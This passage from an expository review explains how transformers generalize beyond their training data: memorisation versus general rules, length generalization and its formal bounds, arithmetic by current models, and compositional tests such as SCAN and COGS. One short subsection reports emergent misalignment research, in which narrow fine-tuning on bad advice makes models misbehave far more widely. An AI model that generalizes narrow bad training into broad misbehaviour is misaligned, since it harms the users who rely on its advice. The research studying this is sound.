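If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted just three constants, and the formula then predicted the networks' outputs very well across three kinds of task. They also found that wider networks have a smaller complexity penalty and memorise more.

Their analysis suggests that the threshold may not be permanent. In a task about drawing coloured balls from urns, networks moved slowly towards memorising even when there were many urns. Raventós and colleagues found no such drift above their threshold in some networks they trained four times as long as usual. This is also consistent with the formula, because with enough tasks the two methods make nearly the same predictions, $\Delta L$ is close to zero, and the switch might take practically forever.

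In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks on sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, according to a table of probabilities. They found evidence of two thresholds in the number of tables used for training. Networks trained on few tables memorised them. Above the first threshold, networks learned a general method but later replaced it with memorising. The time before this replacement roughly quadrupled each time the distance to the second threshold halved. Gibson and colleagues extrapolate that beyond the second threshold the general method would last indefinitely, apparently because the network cannot reliably store that many tables.

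In all these studies, the network's method changes with the number of other tasks, the size of the network and the length of training, never because of anything in the new prompt's own category. The formula also may not apply to novel prompts, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and checked it on sequences from the training tasks and left extending it to new tasks for later work.

### The same fact in different surroundings

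In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) tested whether small transformers can recall a fact in a kind of text where they didn't see it during training, as a person can use a fact from an encyclopedia in a letter. They made up 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, and placed them in ten kinds of background text that differed in the patterns of their other tokens, in the positions of the two fact tokens, or in both. Each fact appeared in only some of the ten kinds during training, and the test placed it in the others.

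Every model eventually mastered the combinations it had trained on. But if each fact had appeared in only one or two kinds of text, most models made severe errors when it appeared in other kinds. When facts always occupied the same positions, which gave the model a strong clue about where to find them, low variety only slightly delayed learning.

After about 3,000 training steps, models trained on moderately varied data recalled facts best in new surroundings. Models trained on the most varied data learned more slowly and needed up to 16,000 steps to catch up.

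A network that recalls every fact in every kind of text has the lowest possible training loss at all levels of variety, but low variety made training less likely to find this solution. To show this, Behnia and colleagues took a network trained with high variety, froze everything except its output layer, and retrained that layer on data in which each fact appeared in only one kind of text. The network still recalled facts perfectly in new surroundings. When they let the rest of the network change as well, its recall got worse.

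### Chess without checks

In chess, a player whose king is under attack is in check and has to respond to the attack. Marosi and Antal (2026) tested whether a model could learn to do this from games in which nobody is ever in check. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, they trained models on such games and then gave them positions from ordinary games, just after the first check.

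The models were surprisingly good at choosing among the legal replies. They ranked the human player's move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on check positions. They were worse at telling which moves were legal. Marosi and Antal tested this with pairs of positions and two moves, each legal on only one of the two boards. The smallest model ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for models trained on checks.

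This is among the best evidence of what a model does with a kind of prompt it was never trained on when the rest of its training data is rich. The models had learned about good moves and the safety of the king from positions without a check. Experiments that withheld data in a different way support this explanation. When Marosi and Antal also removed the training signal from positions where a careless move would expose the king, their estimate of how much the remaining data taught models about check fell by 63%.

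The knowledge was patchy, though. The smallest model gave 57% of its probability to legal moves when a knight gave check, which no piece can block, but 39% when blocking was the only legal reply. Training it on replies to knight checks raised the share to 90% for knight checks but lowered it to 35% when only blocking was legal. Someone who understood the purpose of a reply to check would probably not get worse at blocking after practising other replies.

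Other skills depended much more on their own examples. Marosi and Antal trained a model on a text notation for molecules but left out the training signal for the digit that closes a ring of atoms. The model gave the digit a probability of 0.0004 in places where it belonged.

Even so, models usually learned a missing skill quickly once its data was restored. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on web text with most documents about the programming language Rust removed, predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for a model trained on the full text. When it was then trained on the full text, it closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

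A control experiment in chess suggests that this speed reflects knowledge of the skill itself and not just a general readiness to learn. Marosi and Antal scrambled the labels of the correct replies to check, creating a rule equally hard to learn from scratch. Models that had never trained on replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the true one.

### Broad changes from narrow fine-tuning

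Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on examples of bad advice about car repairs. The examples fit both the rule "give bad advice about cars" and the broader rule "give bad advice". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews findings from 2025 that training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave on a much wider range of prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and still disagree about why it happens.

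In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule to try to get a model that fit the narrow data equally well but behaved better on other prompts. They found no convincing case of this. However, a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would behave on that question afterward. This suggests that earlier training influences which of the possible rules a model learns from the new data.

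### Are data and bias rival explanations?

A claim about what an inductive bias favours is incomplete unless it specifies the training data. Qin and colleagues changed the rule the model learned by changing the copied sentences in the training data. Ahuja and colleagues kept the sentences the same and changed the rule by changing which tokens counted towards the loss. Each result holds only because the other factor, the loss or the data, stayed fixed.

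The same applies to the apparent conflict over whether transformers have a bias towards hierarchical grammar. Petty and Frank seem to have been right that transformers have no built-in tendency to use it. But transformers do tend to extend it to questions if it helps them predict other sentences. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this is because of simplicity. The linear rule is simpler for a single verb, but for a whole set of sentences, one hierarchical grammar can be simpler than a separate linear rule for every connection between words. In their comparisons, transformers generally learned the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar balanced simplicity and fit better than a linear one, and failed to learn it in a case where a linear grammar had the better balance.

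The training data can favour one method while the model's bias favours another, when the first has a lower loss and the second is simpler. In the regression experiments, the data slightly favoured memorising, but the networks' bias outweighed this, at least over the training lengths tested. If two rules agree on all the training text and differ on a prompt outside its support, the data cannot directly favour either rule. It then affects the outcome indirectly, by changing which rule is easier to build from what the model has already learned.

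The training text that matters for the Lisbon report may therefore mention neither Portugal nor the year 2061. A corpus with many sober reports of improbable events should make it easier for a model to learn to read the report as news, while one full of satire with realistic datelines should favour reading it as fiction. Real corpora contain plenty of both, so if Qin and colleagues' results for mixed data carry over, which reading the model learns could depend on the random seed or on when the developers stopped training.

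## Does a rule learned on short inputs carry over to longer ones?

Whether a rule carries over depends on the rule, and researchers can now predict fairly well which ones transformers will extend. Length generalization means applying a rule correctly to inputs longer than any in training. It is the cleanest test of behaviour outside the support, because the experimenter decides where the support ends. If a model trains only on adding numbers of up to five digits, every sum of six-digit numbers has probability zero under the training distribution. Such a sum also has a correct answer, unlike the Lisbon report.

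Suppose a model trains on all ten billion pairs of numbers from 0 to 99,999. At least two procedures fit every example:

1. Add column by column from the right, carrying where necessary, until no digits remain.
2. Do the same for the last five columns, write down any final carry, and stop.

The two procedures have the same training loss, and both give 134,623 for 83,216 + 51,407. For 483,216 + 251,407, the first gives 734,623, but the second ignores the leading 4 and 2 and gives 134,623 again.

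### What goes wrong on longer inputs

One cause of failure is the way transformers track the order of tokens. Many designs give each position in the input its own learned vector (a list of numbers). If no training input has more than 20 tokens, the vector for position 21 keeps its random starting values. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, avoided this by packing many separate problems into each training input and shifting their starting points, so that every position got some training. Their transformers still failed to extend ordinary addition to longer numbers.

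Other designs encode the distance between tokens. RoPE, the most common, rotates each token's vector by an angle that depends on its position. ALiBi lowers the attention scores of distant tokens. A transformer can also work without any position signal, because each token can attend only to earlier ones, which provides some information about their order.

*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) tested these designs on copying ten tokens after a delay. The delay was between 15 and 25 tokens in training and varied more widely in the test. The context was always 256 tokens long, so the models had trained on every position used in the test. Accuracy still dropped at delays not seen in training. RoPE did worst, and the transformer with no position signal did best.

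Attention can also become too diffuse. An attention head divides its attention among tokens in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. If the token it needs scores 5 points higher than each of $n$ others, that token's share is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

which is 94% with 10 other tokens but only 13% with 1,000. A head that picks out the right digit in a short sum may therefore blend it with many others in a long one. Theorists often avoid this by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input's length, which keeps the share close to 100% in this example.

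Finally, a model may learn a shortcut that works only on short inputs. Long chains of carries are rare when adding random numbers, so a model that writes its answer from left to right can usually find each digit by checking a few columns ahead. This fails for 381 + 619 = 1000, where the first digit depends on the last column. Shortcuts are especially likely when the training inputs are too uniform. Zhou and colleagues' transformers could count from one number to another in longer sequences than they had trained on, but not when all the training sequences had the same length.

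### Programs that a transformer can run

To predict which rules will carry over, Zhou and colleagues used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot do general arithmetic on positions, such as halving them.

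Zhou and colleagues' RASP-L conjecture is named after a programming language designed for transformers. It says that a transformer that has nearly mastered its training problems will probably extend a rule to longer inputs if three conditions hold: a single transformer could apply the rule at every length, a simple RASP-L program expresses it, and the training data rules out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs. They suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data, which is the usual simplicity bias with simplicity measured by the length of the RASP-L program.

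A model can count from one number to another with a short procedure. Given 2 and 5, for example, it should write 2, 3, 4, 5. At each step, it can read the last number, stop if that is the endpoint, and otherwise write the next number. This procedure is the same for sequences of any length, and transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly in sequences of 100. On another task, finding the most common symbol, transformers trained on sequences of at most ten symbols still had a median accuracy of 50% on sequences of 60.

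Addition is harder to program in RASP-L because the model has to find the corresponding digits in two numbers, which takes arithmetic on positions. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is also hard because the natural method updates a running answer at each symbol, so it needs as many successive steps as there are symbols. On both tasks, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

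The best evidence for the conjecture is that Zhou and colleagues used it to fix these failures. They labelled the digits with letters, so that 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7" and the model could find matching digits by their labels. They also had the model write the answer starting with the ones digit, so that each carry was available when needed. Most transformers trained with both changes on sums of more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries.

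With labels but the usual digit order, transformers could add random numbers longer than those in training, but they failed when a carry passed through very many digits. More varied carries in the training data also fixed this. For parity, having the model write down its running answer after each 1 helped, and most runs trained on strings longer than 35 then succeeded at length 50. These are real improvements, though going from 40 digits to 50 is a modest extension.

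*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random weights may not learn a short program even when one exists, because it mixes many computations chaotically.

### A proof for an idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture. They replaced ordinary training with a learner that works as follows:

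1. It receives the correct output for every input up to length $n/2$.
2. It considers transformers that can process inputs up to length $n$ and that work in the same way wherever an input starts in the context.
3. Among those that match every training output exactly, it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions.

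The theorem covers rules that one idealized transformer can apply at every length, using position only in repeating patterns or to find nearby tokens. For any such rule, the learner gets every input up to length $n$ right once $n$ is large enough. The proof relies on the cap on complexity, which leaves finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are longer than all of those lengths, only correct algorithms are left.

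A rule qualifies if someone can write it in C-RASP, a language whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. To check whether a text contains "ab", for example, a program counts the *b*s that come immediately after an *a* and checks that there is at least one. A program can also check whether a text is a run of *a*s followed by equally long runs of *b*s and *c*s. No C-RASP program can compute parity, because it can count the 1s but cannot test whether an arbitrarily large count is odd. This fits the earlier finding that transformers often failed to learn an even-number rule that LSTMs learned easily.

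Copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length don't qualify either. For a rule that does qualify, handling the second half of the input requires only a short summary of the first half, whose size grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Copying 1,000 random bits doesn't meet this condition because it requires all 1,000 of them.

Huang and colleagues then trained real transformers on 17 regular languages, using inputs of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four had none. The transformers succeeded on the longer inputs only for the 13 languages with programs.

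This is an impressive result for a theory about an artificial learner, but Huang and colleagues chose each task's training settings by searching for ones that worked well on lengths up to 100, twice the training length. They could not have identified those settings from the loss on short inputs. The successes show that, with suitable settings, ordinary training can find the rule that works on longer inputs, but not that it usually will.

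### How long do the training inputs have to be?

The theorem does not specify how large $n$ must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) answers this for a learner that has unlimited computing power, receives every string up to length $N$ with its correct label, and returns the simplest hypothesis that fits.

A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Learning the rule of an automaton with $c$ states requires strings of length at most $2c - 2$. An automaton for parity needs only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", so the seven strings of up to two symbols, including the empty string, are enough. Transformers trained on far longer strings still fail to extend parity beyond their training lengths, because parity is hard for a transformer even though it is simple for an automaton.

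Context-free grammars can describe nested structures such as brackets. No program can calculate, from the size of two such grammars, a length such that if they agree on all strings up to it, they must also agree on all longer ones. Such a program would let us decide whether any two grammars describe the same language by comparing them on strings up to that length, and mathematicians have proved that no general method for deciding this exists.

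Chen and colleagues found usable bounds for one-layer C-RASP programs and for some with two layers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that C-RASP as a whole has no computable bound. Some finite training length is enough for each rule, but no formula based on program size can always give it. A restricted part of C-RASP does have a computable bound, which grows exponentially with program size. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces this bound to a polynomial by measuring the strings after compressing their repeated parts.

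In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) instead look for a short input that has the same effect on a transformer as a long one. Suppose an attention head averages equally over all the tokens in a text. Its output depends only on their proportions, so a text of two million *a*s and one million *b*s has the same effect as "aab". If two transformers both work like this and agree on "aab", they must also agree on the long text.

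For one-layer transformers with limited numerical precision, they prove that agreement on short inputs guarantees approximate agreement at every length if the short inputs go up to some constant multiple of the larger of these two quantities:

$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\Sigma|^6\, \Delta^7 \left(\frac{\tau L}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between attention scores, $L$ reflects the size of the weights, $|\Sigma|$ is the vocabulary size, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The position signals repeat every $\Delta$ tokens, and $\tau$ is how far back the model can use exact distances. When the second quantity is larger, halving the permitted error quadruples the bound.

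With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the factor $|\Sigma|^6$ alone is about $10^{28}$. Because this is an upper bound, much shorter inputs may be enough, but the formula is not a practical guide for language models. Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound for two-layer transformers with unlimited precision.

All these results assume a learner that has every short input, or two models that agree on all of them, but real training uses only a sample of inputs. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) account for this in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* and find that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones.

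Suppose a model must report whether a text contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. For texts of up to 14 letters the answer is always "no", so a model that always answers "no" fits any number of them. Even at 15 letters, hardly any random text contains the full set. Much longer texts often do, so each one is more likely to show that the model's rule is wrong.

Henry and colleagues' transformers have fixed numerical precision and no position signals. The training strings are random, and the learner draws weight settings at random until one fits them all exactly. (The same results hold, with a different constant, for a learner that picks any setting that fits.) With high probability, the error rate on longer strings is at most

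$$\frac{A}{N \cdot a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\left(\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of strings, $K$ is their maximum length, $s$ is the size of the alphabet and $A$ is a constant that depends on the models. $C$ is a threshold length: two transformers of the given sizes that agree on every string up to length $C$ agree on all strings. The term $a_C(K)$ is the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ attempts, each with a $1/s$ chance of success.

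With two symbols and $C = 10$, $a_C(K)$ is 1/1,024 at length 10 and 0.59 at length 20. Increasing the length from 10 to 20 therefore cuts the number of strings needed for a given guarantee by a factor of about 600. Below length 10, the formula gives no guarantee for any number of strings.

Henry and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained transformers in the ordinary way and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. To match the theory, they kept only runs that classified every training example correctly. They caution that the constants are too large to give realistic numbers for particular models.

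### Learning length from another task

Training a model on longer inputs for one task can sometimes help it handle longer inputs on a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. Models trained only on this task did not learn to add longer numbers. The researchers then added two tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. In the best runs, the models could then add numbers well beyond 16 digits, often up to 32.

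Addition did not improve when the extra task was to copy the first number, so longer inputs alone were not enough. For the addition tasks, transfer was strongest when the longer training length was at most twice the shorter one.

The results also varied widely across five seeds, though the runs differed only in their initial weights. Within a single run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell sharply during training. This resembles the swings that Qin and colleagues found in how models formed questions.

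General pretraining helped too. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of SmolLM, a small language model with 360 million parameters, on reversed addition and on finding paths through mazes. On both tasks, later checkpoints generalized to longer inputs better than earlier ones, even though the model had scored close to zero on reversed addition before fine-tuning.

Related tasks can also interfere with each other. In Nevermann and Gros's copying experiments, adding a second copying task mostly worsened performance at new delays for transformers with RoPE, while the other designs had mixed results. Cai and colleagues also used RoPE but found mostly positive transfer, so the position signal alone cannot explain the interference.

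Another solution is to change the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. On tasks such as parity and addition, these models generalized to longer inputs better than ordinary transformers did. But a survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), finds that many fixes that work in small models trained from scratch are hard to apply to large models after pretraining.

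### Long sums in current models

Length generalization is hard to test in commercial models because outsiders don't know the longest sums in the training data. A model can also make more mistakes on longer problems even if it has learned the correct rule. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 1,000 steps without error only 37% of the time. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model follows a different rule on long inputs, and the kinds of mistakes it makes are more informative.

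In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study from February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues asked models to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. When the models did not run code, they all became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's addition errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's. In one, the model misaligned the numbers, as if it had shifted one of them by a few places. In the other, it misjudged a borderline carry, where a column added up to 9 or 10. The carry mistakes looked much like independent slips. The alignment mistakes partly reflected the tokenizer. GPT-5's tokenizer divides long numbers into groups of three digits, and the model was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

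*A model of errors in transformers* (January 2026) fits a formula that predicts accuracy from the length of the problem. The formula worked for addition by two models but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt made Gemini Pro follow a specified digit-by-digit procedure, the formula worked for it too. It may have failed without that prompt because Gemini Pro normally uses different procedures at different lengths.

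The newest leading models do much better when they are allowed long outputs. On 31 October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reported a comparison on 220 problems, with up to 32,768 output tokens allowed for each. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All their mistakes were on the 40 sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits, and GPT-6.1 Sol still got 37 of those right.

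Small models that answer directly do much worse. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small open models prompts such as "23 × 47 =" and allowed at most ten tokens for the answer. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of products of two-digit numbers right, but only 0.8% of products of a three-digit and a four-digit number. When another model, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Its method is evidently more reliable for a digit's parity than for the digit itself.

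The available figures for long procedures, other than arithmetic with large numbers, are for older models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025) measured how many values a model could look up and add in one response while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (May 2026) reported that accuracy on written arithmetic procedures was on average about 43 percentage points lower with 95 steps than with five. That average included some small models.

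Even a perfect score would not guarantee success on longer problems. Mohsenvand proves this for calculations in which each step can depend on all the earlier ones, as when a model writes out its reasoning. For any finite set of tests, he constructs a model that passes them all but fails on a longer calculation. As the text grows, one of the model's attention heads gradually raises the wrong answer's score until it exceeds the right answer's.

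Mohsenvand's own system avoids the problem by showing a small model only three cells of a worksheet at a time, with no record of earlier steps. Column addition has only 242 possible views, and Mohsenvand checked all of them, along with the views for other operations, 2,446 in total. A longer sum only repeats the same views, so the model's steps are correct at any length, provided the ordinary code that moves it around the worksheet is also correct. The method needs a complete list of the situations the model can face, which exists for column addition but not for continuing a news report.

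## Can models combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways?

Nearly all the situations a news report might describe consist of familiar things, even though nobody could list every situation. The 2061 report from Lisbon combines a parliament, a pension fund and an army in a new way, but any large corpus has plenty of text about each. A model that has learned how such parts combine therefore has a basis for continuing the report, while a model that relies on matching the prompt to similar passages does not, because there are none.

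Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Neural networks can do this, sometimes extremely well, but how well they do depends on how varied the training data is and whether the model can write out intermediate steps.

### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a test called SCAN, in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. Suppose the training set contains only these five examples:

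> walk → WALK
> walk twice → WALK WALK
> run → RUN
> run twice → RUN RUN
> jump → JUMP

A compositional hypothesis translates the verb and repeats the result if "twice" follows. A lookup hypothesis stores the five examples in a table and, for any other command, gives the answer to the first stored command with the same last word. Both fit the training set perfectly, but for "jump twice" the compositional hypothesis gives JUMP JUMP and the lookup hypothesis gives WALK WALK.

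The real test has 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left after walk around left". Lake and Baroni trained LSTMs and other recurrent networks on a random 80% of them, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. One network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands.

But when the training set included "jump" only on its own, along with every kind of command for the other verbs, the best network got only 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. When "turn left" was the isolated command instead, the best score was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the action for "turn left" also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network could learn how to use it. The action JUMP occurred in only one answer.

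Even the networks that did well on "turn left" made strange mistakes. One correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", a pattern that neither of the two simple hypotheses predicts.

### New roles for familiar words

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a similar test made from English sentences. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical notation that records who did what. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes sentences where it is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog".

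Transformers and LSTMs scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and averaged 16–35% on new combinations. Across seeds, accuracy on new combinations had a standard deviation of 6–8 points, while accuracy on familiar sentences hardly varied. The models had more trouble with phrases in new roles than with single words in new roles. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training, and transformers scored about 0% when such phrases became subjects.

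*ReCOGS* (2023) showed that part of the problem was the notation, because incidental details of the required output had a large effect on accuracy. But Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found that a more important cause was how few kinds of noun phrase the training sentences contained. They added more kinds, one after another, but never put a phrase like "the cake on the plate" in the subject position. Each row of the table includes the additions above it.

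| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on the new subjects (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing new in kind, only more sentences | 1.7 |
| Subjects like "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2 |
| Objects of the same kind | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two invented constructions with nonsense words | 92.4 |

The first row rules out training set size as the explanation. The tenses are also a useful check because they add variety without adding noun phrases. Their effect was smaller than the variation between seeds. Moisio and colleagues found the same pattern in SCAN. With enough extra nonsense verbs in the training set, transformers could usually handle "jump" in new commands.

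Some researchers have argued that the test with "the cake on the plate" is unfair because nothing in the original training set shows that such a phrase can be a subject. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand familiar structures in new positions. Both sides have a point. The training sentences fit both the rule "these phrases can go wherever a noun can" and the rule "these phrases can only be objects", so a model can reach the same training loss with either. Preferring the first rule means using human expectations as the standard. Adding variety to the training set probably helps because it makes one general rule for noun phrases simpler than a separate restriction for each kind.

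Other researchers have raised the scores by changing the training method or the architecture. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), training on many related tasks raised transformers' scores above 70% on the hardest parts of both tests. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on SCAN for a specialized architecture that is given a description of the grammar. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), Fu and Liu used ordinary fine-tuning on two larger assistant models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models scored 81–82% on COGS but only 12–18% on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences than those in training.

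### Multiplication and other long chains

SCAN and COGS need only a few combining steps. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of steps, using multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew.

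Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed all the working.

To find out why, they broke each problem into its steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are:

1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write 3 and carry 6.
2. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28.
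3. Add the carried 6 to get 34, which makes the answer 343.

For each intermediate result, the researchers checked whether the whole calculation leading to it had occurred in the training data. Such calculations were much more common in problems the model solved than in problems it got wrong. The researchers concluded that transformers mostly match stored pieces of calculations instead of applying the procedure. This correlation is only suggestive, because problems with few familiar pieces may also be harder for other reasons. In further support of their conclusion, 82.3% of the model's correct answers when multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number followed working that contained at least one error.

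Dziri and colleagues also argued that failure on long problems is nearly inevitable, because a small chance of error at each step compounds and models rarely recover from a mistake. But a model can recover if it checks and corrects its work.

Leading models can now multiply much longer numbers than the 2023 models could, when they have room to write out their working. The earlier failures were therefore not due to a permanent limit of transformers, though they may still be informative about models that have to answer immediately.

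### Why written steps help

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving small transformers strings of six letters and a sequence of operations to apply. In the simplest version, each operation replaces every letter with another according to a fixed table. If the first operation turns *a* into *q* and the second turns *q* into *d*, applying both turns *a* into *d*.

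Some models trained only on the final string, while others also trained on the string after each operation. On new sequences of two to six familiar operations, the models trained only on final strings scored 0%, and the models that wrote out each step were nearly perfect.

Pruthi and colleagues found out why models without intermediate steps had done much better in some earlier studies. With other operations, different sequences often have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as doing these in the opposite order. A model that has learned one sequence can therefore get the other right without combining anything. The models scored 70% when every test sequence had a rough equivalent in training and 4% when none did.

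Llama 3 8B, a much larger pretrained model, showed a similar effect. Fine-tuning it to predict the outputs of computer programs raised its accuracy substantially on programs that did the same job as one in the fine-tuning set, but only a little on the others.

Even the models that wrote out their steps did worse when operations appeared in positions where those operations had rarely appeared in training. The pension fund that commands soldiers in the Lisbon report is a similar case, because ordinary text describes such funds investing money and paying retirees, but hardly ever in that role.

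Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination should count as new only if its overall effect is new, which is a useful way to think about prompts. If the corpus contained a report of a railway company taking over the Danish state, a model might be able to continue much of the Lisbon report by analogy. Without a similar report, it would have to work out the consequences itself. A base model continuing a news report can do little of this in the text it writes, since journalists don't usually write out the reasoning behind their next sentence.

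### How one layer passes a result to the next

Any combining that doesn't happen on the page has to happen inside the network. Researchers understand one simple case well: copying a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the made-up words "blick dorn vash" and, much later, ends with "blick dorn". A transformer can predict "vash", even if these words have never occurred together before. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, studied how two attention heads in successive layers do this. If we treat each word as one token, it works as follows:

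1. At every position, the first head attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token. The position of "vash" now also carries the information "comes after *dorn*".
2. At the end of the prompt, the second head looks for an earlier position with the information "comes after *dorn*". It finds the position of "vash".
3. The second head copies "vash" from there, which raises its probability as the next token.

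Researchers call the second head an induction head. Its score for an earlier position $s$ is roughly

$$x_t^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, x_{s-1}$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the last token of the prompt and $x_{s-1}$ is the vector for the token just before position $s$. The first head uses the matrix $W_{OV}$ to write its information, and the second head uses $W_{QK}$ to search for it. In the trained network, the product of the two matrices was close to a multiple of the identity matrix, plus noise. The score is then roughly proportional to $x_t^\top x_{s-1}$, which tends to be highest when the two tokens are the same. Nothing in this calculation depends on which token it is, so it also works for new combinations.

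Song and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences with a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens. After about 2,000 steps, its matrices suddenly aligned and it learned the rule for copying the segment. It could then copy 25-token segments with different token frequencies. A one-layer network never learned the rule. Variety in the repeated segments also mattered. When they came from a fixed list of fewer than about 740, the two-layer network failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, though it could memorise short lists.

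Large language models also rely on induction heads. Song and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B math word problems in which odd symbols such as "@%" replaced the names and objects. The model's accuracy fell from 87% to 10% when they disabled 250 induction heads, but only to 76% when they disabled 250 randomly chosen heads.

This is composition, since neither head could do the job alone, but it needs an earlier example in the prompt. Induction heads can help a model keep using the same name for the fund's director, but they can't help it work out who would command the army, because the prompt contains no earlier case to copy.

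### When is composition guaranteed?

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, prove that combining skills works under certain conditions. They start with a general model $p_b$ and several specialists $p_1, \dots, p_k$, and combine their predictions for each token:

$$\hat p(y_t \mid \text{text so far}) \propto p_b(y_t \mid \text{text so far}) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_i(y_t \mid \text{text so far})}{p_b(y_t \mid \text{text so far})}$$

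In one example, the general model copies a string of letters. One specialist copies the string but changes every A to B, and another changes every C to D. Where the input has an A, the second specialist matches the general model, so its ratio is 1 and the first specialist determines the output. Where the input has a C, the second specialist determines the output. So the combined model makes both changes, although each specialist makes only one.

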